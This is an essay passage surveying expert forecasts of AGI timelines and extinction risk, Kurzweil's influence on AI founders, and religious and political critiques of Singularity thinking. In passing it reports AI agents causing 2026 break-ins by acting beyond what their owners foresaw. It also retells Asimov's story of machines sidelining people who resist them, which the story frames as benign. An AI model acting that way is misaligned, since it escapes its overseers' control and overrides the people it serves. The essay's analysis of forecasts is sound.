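The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, an AAAI fellow, replied in the same magazine in November. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive and used the answers to draw a conclusion about its danger, though someone can expect it in 40 years and still be very worried about it. Russell later compared dismissing a distant risk to finding an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069 and deciding it was too early to worry.

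Dafoe and Russell were right about this, and the two polls conflict much less than Etzioni supposed. Müller and Bostrom's typical respondent expected human-level machines in the 2040s and thought superintelligence would probably follow within another 30 years. In Etzioni's poll, that respondent would have chosen "more than 25 years", and Etzioni would have counted that respondent as unconcerned. The fellows who chose "never" are better evidence for his view, but they were a quarter of the sample, and nobody asked the rest whether they were worried.

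### The same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues (2017) wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They asked about a much more demanding milestone than Müller and Bostrom had: when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Other respondents, chosen at random, answered a similar question about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

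The team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, for which the team expanded the list to six conferences and journals and paid people $50 to reply.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Every task: 10% chance by | Every task: 50% chance by | Every occupation: 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
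| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The 2023 survey recruited from more conferences, but that doesn't explain the jump, because researchers from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

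*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey, which was sent to 2,652 conference authors and produced a forecast of 2060, but defined the milestone differently. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

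### How wording moves the date

In the 2023 survey, the forecast dates for machines doing every task and every occupation are 69 years apart. This gap makes little sense, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Respondents to both questions came from the same population and were asked to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt.

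Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possible reasons. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have reminded people how much each job involves. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Some respondents may also have imagined employers actually replacing everyone, despite being told not to. That mistake is easy to make, since Sarma and colleagues also describe the question about occupations as requiring economic deployment.

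The answers also depend on whether the survey fixes the year or the probability. Half the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, and their combined answers reached 50% at 34 years. The published estimate of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

To combine the answers, the team fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The choice of average can matter a lot when a few people give very late dates. If three people answer 2030, 2040 and 2500, their median is 2040 but their mean is 2190. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the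 median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081.

I would not rely on any of these dates to within twenty years. The differences between surveys are more informative, because the answers changed while the wording and method stayed nearly the same.

### What a 5% chance of catastrophe means

In all three surveys, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that machines better than people at everything would prove "extremely bad" for humanity, with extinction as the example. In 2023 the team also asked each person one of three more direct questions about human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power:

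| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | none | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control future advanced AI | none | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future advances in AI | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the probability of extinction from loss of control should not be higher than the probability of extinction from AI overall. Naming a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

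People who find 5% alarming compare it with the risks we accept elsewhere. Few people would board an aeroplane with a one in 20 chance of crashing, and 5% of eight billion lives is 400 million. Others are reassured because they compare it with predictions of doom. The median researcher thought catastrophe very unlikely, 68% thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, and 42% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. Both groups are reading the survey correctly, but its results contradict the claim that researchers expect AI to kill everyone and the claim, made in Etzioni's headline, that they see no threat.

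The number may also mean very little. In a 2023 experiment, people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when the question listed rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, doubts that this applies to AI researchers. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher numbers, which suggests that reflection does not sharply lower the estimate.

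Critics also suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. But the invitation didn't mention risk, and the median was still 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or not at all about the effects of superhuman machines. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the result. AI Impacts concedes that some respondents may have had a disaster other than literal extinction in mind.

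Between 2022 and 2023, the average chance researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, even though they now expected AI to beat humans at all tasks thirteen years sooner. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* nevertheless described researchers as "increasingly concerned".

### Do experts' dates differ from everyone else's?

A survey of experts is useful only if expertise improves predictions. Armstrong and Sotala doubted that it did in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a collection of 257 published predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, taking the middle of any range.

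The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in about 15 to 25 years, regardless of when the forecast was made. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Forecasters may favour dates about twenty years away because they are soon enough to make the work sound important but late enough that nobody will check them during the forecasters' careers.

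Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed it in 2007 and named it after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. In the version they tested, forecasters expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About 17% would have done so if the predicted dates had been scattered evenly over the 60 years around the expected death.

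This is good evidence against the strict version of the law, but not against the looser claim that people expect AI within their lifetimes. A 45-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years expects to live to see it, whether or not fear of death influenced the forecast. Kurzweil doesn't fit the twenty-year pattern well, since he chose 2029 thirty years in advance. He would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045.

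Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made the same predictions, was the result of a mistake. Armstrong repeated the finding with Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh in their 2014 paper on famous AI predictions. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. It did label 62 predictions as resting on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument, and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read this as a list of experts. Kurzweil, Brooks and Good each appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons for a particular prediction.

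Both men accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's actual group:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the data are sparse. People who work on AGI predict much as futurists do, while other AI researchers are more cautious, and everyone else is more cautious still. This doesn't show who is right, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. After the correction, every group except the most cautious one still tended to predict AI in 10 to 25 years.

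### Forecasts in late 2026

Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates over five years, though forecasters still disagree greatly.

The AI Futures Project publishes the best-known forecasts of an early arrival of superhuman AI. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how it might arrive in 2027. They considered that the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. That December, the *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than previously forecast. By April 2026, the group's expected dates were getting earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three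 months.

The sharpest change came in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, a 50% chance before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

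Their main reason was METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. A forecast that moves this far because of one uncertain measurement could move back just as quickly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists other people who brought their dates forward that month, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics.

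A larger panel expects a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, defined as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, said 2047. Because the 2050 estimate assumes that AGI happens, it implies only a 40% overall chance of AGI by then, half of the 80%. The date by which the typical expert sees a 50% chance falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

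Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, had argued for timelines of several decades. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the questions for 2025 as people who expected it later, so comparing their recent predictions can't easily settle the argument. Two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how soon high scores will transform research or the economy.

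### How far the experts moved

Kurzweil's date was 32 years earlier than the researchers' 50% date in the 2016 survey and 18 years earlier than their date in the 2023 survey. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, since a machine could pass his Turing test long before it did every task more cheaply than people. His date was only 11 years earlier than that of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, who considered an easier milestone.

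Researchers' combined forecasts gave Kurzweil's date of 2029 a little more than a 10% chance in both 2016 and 2023. When Grace's team surveyed researchers in 2016, they gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2025. In the 2023 survey, they gave the same chance for 2027. Kurzweil was far more confident than the field, but the field had not ruled out his prediction. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected AI to surpass the best human researchers two years before his date, though this would not mean that robots could do manual work as well as people.

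AI has progressed faster than the researchers predicted on several questions that we can already check. In 2023 they thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis three years later, in November 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that its median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of the test's questions soon after the survey closed.

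AI researchers may have been especially slow to see how well AI would do their own work. In 2016, respondents who had studied in North America expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in about 11 years and AI researchers in about 124. In 2023 the team asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and the most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics.

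## How the forecasts spread and why critics call them religious

Few AI researchers shared Kurzweil's confidence in his 2029 forecast, but he reached far more people than they did. It helped that he was already a successful inventor who held dozens of patents and had worked on electronic synthesizers, early software for reading printed text, and devices for blind people. His books became bestsellers. According to Becker's chapter *Machines of Loving Grace*, Bill Gates once praised Kurzweil as the best forecaster of AI he knew, although the volunteers who marked Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 judged fewer than half of them right.

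### From the bestseller list to Google

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010), who studies religion, lists many signs of Kurzweil's growing fame. He reports that the 2009 Tribeca Film Festival chose *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about Kurzweil, from more than 2,200 submissions, and that the film sold out before the general public could buy tickets. In February 2011, *TIME* put Kurzweil's forecast on its cover under the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", although he had given 2045 as the date for merging with machines, not for immortality.

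The forecasts drew attention from people who did not necessarily agree with them. Geraci counts a 2008 special issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine with about 385,000 readers, as evidence that professionals took the Singularity seriously. But most of its contributors thought that a machine equal to the brain was centuries away, and some objected to discussing the idea at all. Geraci also surveyed robotics enthusiasts and found that 30% had read at least one book by Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec or a like-minded author. However, the respondents were volunteers recruited through hobby websites, and what they had read is weak evidence of what they believed.

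Congress also invited Kurzweil to testify in favour of a bill to fund nanotechnology research, which became law in December 2003. Geraci credits lobbying by Kurzweil and others with doubling the money for this research. Many scientists and companies also wanted the funding, so it is hard to say how much difference his testimony made.

In 2008 Kurzweil and Diamandis founded Singularity University at a NASA research park in California, with funding from Google, the software company Autodesk and others. It is not an accredited university. Its nine-week course for graduates cost about $25,000 in the early years, and shorter courses for executives cost about $15,000. More than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 graduate places. Kurzweil's books served as textbooks, and its students included company managers and advisers to heads of government. In 2012 Google hired Kurzweil as a director of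 engineering, at the personal invitation of its co-founder Larry Page. He worked on software for understanding language, and the job made his forecasts look more respectable.

### What the founders of AI companies took from him

The best evidence of Kurzweil's influence on AI itself comes from Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Legg told TIME that he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while working as a software engineer and concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He then went back to university for a doctorate on machine superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* quotes the two points that convinced him: computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. Neither point depends on Kurzweil's claims about brain implants or a law that governs all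 of evolution.

Legg is recalling events from two decades earlier, but he also gave the 2028 date in a published interview in 2011, long before such forecasts were common. Most researchers dismissed the forecast, and Legg says that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, thought he was "pretty crazy". Kurzweil's book helped to start one of the leading AI companies, but the technique that made the company successful came largely from people who didn't believe the forecast.

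There is less evidence about Dario Amodei of Anthropic. His sister and co-founder Daniela told Bloomberg Businessweek that he first became interested in AI as a student, after reading *The Singularity Is Near*. He nevertheless took a doctorate in biophysics and moved into AI only in 2014, when Andrew Ng recruited him to Baidu. Neural networks had by then greatly improved computer vision, and by his own account it was these results that impressed him.

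Other leaders are linked to Kurzweil only by a resemblance or an endorsement. Fisher and Severini see a clear debt to Kurzweil's movement in Sam Altman's 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", but Altman could have learned about Moore's law from any computer engineer. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, praised Kurzweil's 2024 book on its jacket. This shows goodwill towards Kurzweil, but Suleyman had already been building AI for fourteen years by then.

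The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, says that prominent members of the Biden administration expected something loosely like Vinge's Singularity to arrive soon. He says this belief was the main reason the United States stopped selling its most advanced AI chips to China. He relies on private conversations, so nobody else can check this. The administration's public explanation was that China could use the chips for weapons and surveillance, a concern that doesn't depend on believing in a Singularity.

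### Hope and fear in newspapers and polls

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) examined whether *The New York Times* wrote about AI mostly as a threat, as the headlines about Hawking and Musk might suggest. They collected more than three million articles that the newspaper published between January 1986 and mid-2016, and picked out about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers rated each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and marked any specific hopes or fears.

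Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Coverage of AI fell to its lowest level in 1995 and rose steeply from 2009, and both kinds of article became more common. The share of these articles about losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level. Hopes for medicine grew too, while hopes that AI would make work easier gave way to fears about jobs.

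The tripling was less dramatic than it sounds, because the workers marked only 231 mentions of losing control in three decades. Some of those were probably mistakes, since a single worker's mark was enough to count. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, 19% of the marked paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two marks would have removed these errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases. Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015, which makes it less likely that the trend came from one newspaper's editors.

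Celebrities didn't start the rise. One of the study's examples of the fear is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit their research. Horvitz had convened their panel, so he was measuring some coverage that his own work had helped create.

Polls give a gloomier picture than the newspaper did. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute found that 62% of Americans were concerned about AI and 21% were excited. The institute's director wants to halt the development of more powerful systems, so a second source is useful. The Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on the subject, found in June 2025 that 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Neither poll shows how many people expect extinction, because respondents may have been concerned about their jobs, their privacy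 or their children's homework.

### The comparison with religion

Geraci calls the forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec "Apocalyptic AI" because he thinks they have the same structure as ancient Jewish and Christian prophecies about the end of the world.

| Part of the story | Ancient apocalypses | Kurzweil and Moravec, in Geraci's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | evil makes good people suffer | bodies limit learning, then die |
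| What will end it | God, soon | evolution and technology, soon |
| New bodies | glorified and angelic | robotic or virtual |
| The dead | God raises them | computers recreate them |
| The world to come | a kingdom free of evil | a universe full of immortal minds |

Kurzweil himself uses religious language. He describes his work as a spiritual quest, and Fisher and Severini report that when someone asked him in a documentary whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, went further and registered a church called Way of the Future for the worship of a godhead based on AI, as Epstein describes in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*.

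The writer Meghan O'Gieblyn recognised the pattern from her own former faith. She explained in WNYC Studios' *Salvation Through Technology?* that her Bible college teachers believed God had settled each person's salvation before birth. After losing her faith, she read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 2006. *God in the Machine* (O'Gieblyn, 2017) quotes the book's promise that humanity would be able to "change the nature of mortality". A believer in predestination can't change who will be saved, and similarly, if the law of accelerating returns really is a law, people can do little about the Singularity.

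Geraci also argues that widespread Jewish and Christian beliefs produced these forecasts. His evidence is a contrast with Japan, where Shinto priests performed ceremonies when factories installed their first robots, and where the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. The contrast supports the modest view that religion affects how people respond to machines. It doesn't show that the wish to escape death came from Christianity, since Chinese emperors were searching for elixirs of immortality two centuries before Christ.

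Even if Geraci is right about the forecasts' origin, that doesn't show whether they are true. A chemist who got an idea from a dream would still have to test it, and the dream would not affect the result. Geraci accepts this, and says the forecasts matter for their influence, whether or not they are plausible. Their resemblance to religious prophecy is also weak evidence against them. Nuclear war would destroy cities in fire from the sky, much as in the Book of Revelation, but that is no reason to doubt that nuclear missiles exist.

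The comparison with religion has one legitimate use. If a story about defeating death appeals to people whatever the evidence, we can't infer much from its popularity about whether it is true, and we should ask for better reasons to believe it. The science writer John Horgan, who was among the contributors who attacked the idea of the Singularity in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, still makes the comparison. He says in *The Singularity Cult* that believers worship technology, but he now takes the Singularity seriously, partly because ChatGPT surprised him.

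The comparison with religion fits warnings of catastrophe less well. An essay for the Social Science Research Council notes that upheaval comes before paradise in many stories about AI, as it does in many Jewish and Christian ones. But Bostrom promises no paradise in his argument, and the outcome depends on choices that people have yet to make. He also explicitly rejected Kurzweil's and Vinge's arguments about timing and used surveys of experts instead.

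Fisher and Severini reply that this may have reintroduced the same ideas unnoticed, because many of the people he surveyed attended AGI conferences and had probably absorbed them. That is a fair criticism of his survey, but it applies less to Grace's later surveys, which did not recruit from AGI conferences.

### Eugenics and salvation

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published a political criticism of the effort to build AGI. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism (an optimistic, libertarian form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism (which looks forward to humanity spreading through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism (doing the most good possible) and longtermism (giving great weight to the distant future). Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind these movements come from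 the British and American eugenics movement, which tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. In their view, the prejudices of eugenics survive in the effort to build AGI, which harms marginalised people and concentrates power while its leaders talk of safety and benefiting humanity.

The movements have historical links and have shared members. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Bostrom was active on the Extropians' email list in the 1990s and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

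But a link between two movements in 1957 is poor evidence about what an engineer believes today, and many people who build AI belong to none of the seven groups. The groups also disagree about a great deal. For example, many Extropians wanted governments to leave technology alone, while many effective altruists want strict rules for AI. Accusing a particular person or company of prejudice therefore requires evidence about that person or company.

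Gebru and Torres's practical advice doesn't depend on the history. They want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks, because engineers can then work out how to make each one safe. If a program only reads X-rays, for example, a hospital can test it on thousands of them. Nobody can list everything a general system might do, and the break-ins of 2026 happened when agents did things their owners hadn't foreseen. But narrow systems can also be dangerous. In 2022 researchers reversed the goal of a program for designing medicines, and in under six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that it rated as likely to be toxic, including a known nerve agent.

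In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Becker objects that the forecasts treat political problems as engineering problems. His example is Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", in which machines too complicated for anyone to understand run the world economy and, for humanity's own good, quietly move aside the people who resist them. The story presents this as a happy ending. Becker thinks the Singularity has the same appeal, because one technical solution would settle every dispute over who gets what. He calls this an "ideology of technological salvation" and argues that people who accept physical limits can see more clearly which political choices they have.

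The criticism is strongest against the promise of no poverty after the Singularity. The world already produces enough food for everyone, yet hundreds of millions of people go hungry, so greater abundance would not by itself ensure that everyone gets a share. The criticism is less fair to Amodei, who wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that people would probably have to fight for a good outcome.

Farrell admires Becker's book but concedes that these visions of the future are "not inherently stupid", and that without them the first breakthroughs might never have happened. He compares the believers to the Calvinists in Max Weber's theory, whose fear of damnation made them work hard and save, which helped create modern capitalism. In June 2025, Farrell also doubted that current methods would soon lead to self-improving AI, but METR's measurements at Anthropic have since made that doubt harder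 to maintain.

### Two views of history

Fisher and Severini try to explain why well-informed people disagree so deeply about AGI. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, from "skeptics", who don't, and divide each camp into a strong and a weak form. Among the transformationalists, Kurzweil considers the change inevitable, while Bostrom considers it likely. Among the skeptics, Modis makes his own long-range forecasts using different curves, while the philosopher Margaret Boden doubts the value of looking so far ahead.

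According to Fisher and Severini, the two camps disagree about whether something that isn't alive can be intelligent, how we would know, and how long a stretch of history a forecaster should use. They also disagree about whether new ideas will arrive faster than the obstacles to further progress. If ideas arrive faster, growth accelerates towards a singularity; otherwise it stagnates. Fisher and Severini believe that science can't prove either camp right on these questions, and that the dispute is mainly about history and philosophy rather than technology.

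The long argument between Kurzweil and Modis over how far progress is from its limit fits this description well, because no fact about a particular computer chip would settle it.

One of Modis's smaller forecasts shows how such a disagreement can be settled. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, though he warned that the number was only a rough guide. Fisher and Severini put American use at around 92% and still rising. Modis was right that growth would slow, which was inevitable because use cannot exceed 100%. But he expected 28% of people to stay offline, more than three times the actual share. People with different views of history can therefore still find out who was wrong, although they may have to wait much longer to test a forecast about all of human progress.

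We can know that a trend has stopped without knowing why. Becker points out that the human speed record rose from about 35 miles an hour, on a horse, to nearly 25,000 in 1969, when Apollo 10 returned from the Moon, and has barely changed since. Becker blames the enormous cost of going faster, but says the root cause is arguably political, because only governments could pay. A rocket expert in 1969 could still have failed to predict the end of the trend by misjudging what voters would pay for.

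Other disagreements are more technical than Fisher and Severini suggest. They place the economist Daron Acemoglu among the strong sceptics because he refuses to forecast more than ten years ahead. But he also argues that where there is no good measure of success, a model has to learn by copying people, and so won't do better than they do. AI has since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians, but this doesn't refute him, because a computer can check a proof. A better test would be an experiment to see whether AI can manage a company better than the managers it learned from.

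Fisher and Severini also worry that believing AGI is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. If enough companies and governments think that AGI is coming and that the first to build it will win, they will race to build it. Legg's career is a small example. This makes Kurzweil's 2029 date harder to judge, because if his readers help to meet it, the result will be partly due to their work rather than to any law of progress.

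### Who gains

People on every side accuse their opponents of having something to sell, and they are often right.

Money is part of the reason people promote these forecasts. Kurzweil sells books and lectures, and Singularity University sold courses on the future he predicted. AI companies raise money based on what they say their products will do. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, makes fun of chief executives who promise utopia for seven trillion dollars, a sum it attributes to Altman. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* is very critical of the companies, but it calls profit "only part of the picture" and describes many of the people building AGI as sincere believers. Legg formed his belief years before there was any money in AGI.

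Warning about AI can also bring in money. Organisations that work on AI risk need donors who are worried about it, and Bloomberg Businessweek reports a suspicion that companies talk about danger to make their products seem more powerful. One way to judge whether a warning is sincere is to look at what people give up to make it. Hinton gave up his job at Google. In February 2025 Anthropic's staff feared that a model due for release within days might help people make biological weapons. They offered to finish the tests in 72 hours without sleep, but Amodei told them to take longer. After almost a week they decided the model was less capable than they had feared, and the company released it slightly late. That is some evidence of sincerity, though a few days' delay cost little to a company that investors were about to value at more than $60 billion.

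Critics much less often examine the motives of people who dismiss the forecasts. Marc Andreessen, who accused company bosses of wanting rules that would keep out competitors, invests in start-ups that such rules would burden. Ng was working for Baidu when he called the warnings premature, and Yann LeCun was working for Meta when he dismissed fears of extinction. Authors who attack the forecasts also have books to sell. University researchers had their reputations to consider. When Legg told job applicants at DeepMind how soon AGI might arrive, many thought it was "completely bonkers", and a young academic who agreed with him in public in 2010 would have taken a real risk.

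A motive for making a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't prove it false. Anyone can check Kurzweil's arithmetic or Bostrom's reasoning without trusting either man. Checking what the newest AI systems can do is much harder because, as Farrell points out, AI companies have a near monopoly on the data. Their interests therefore matter most when they describe unreleased models, whether they promise a cure for cancer, warn of a new weapon or assure the public that everything is under control.
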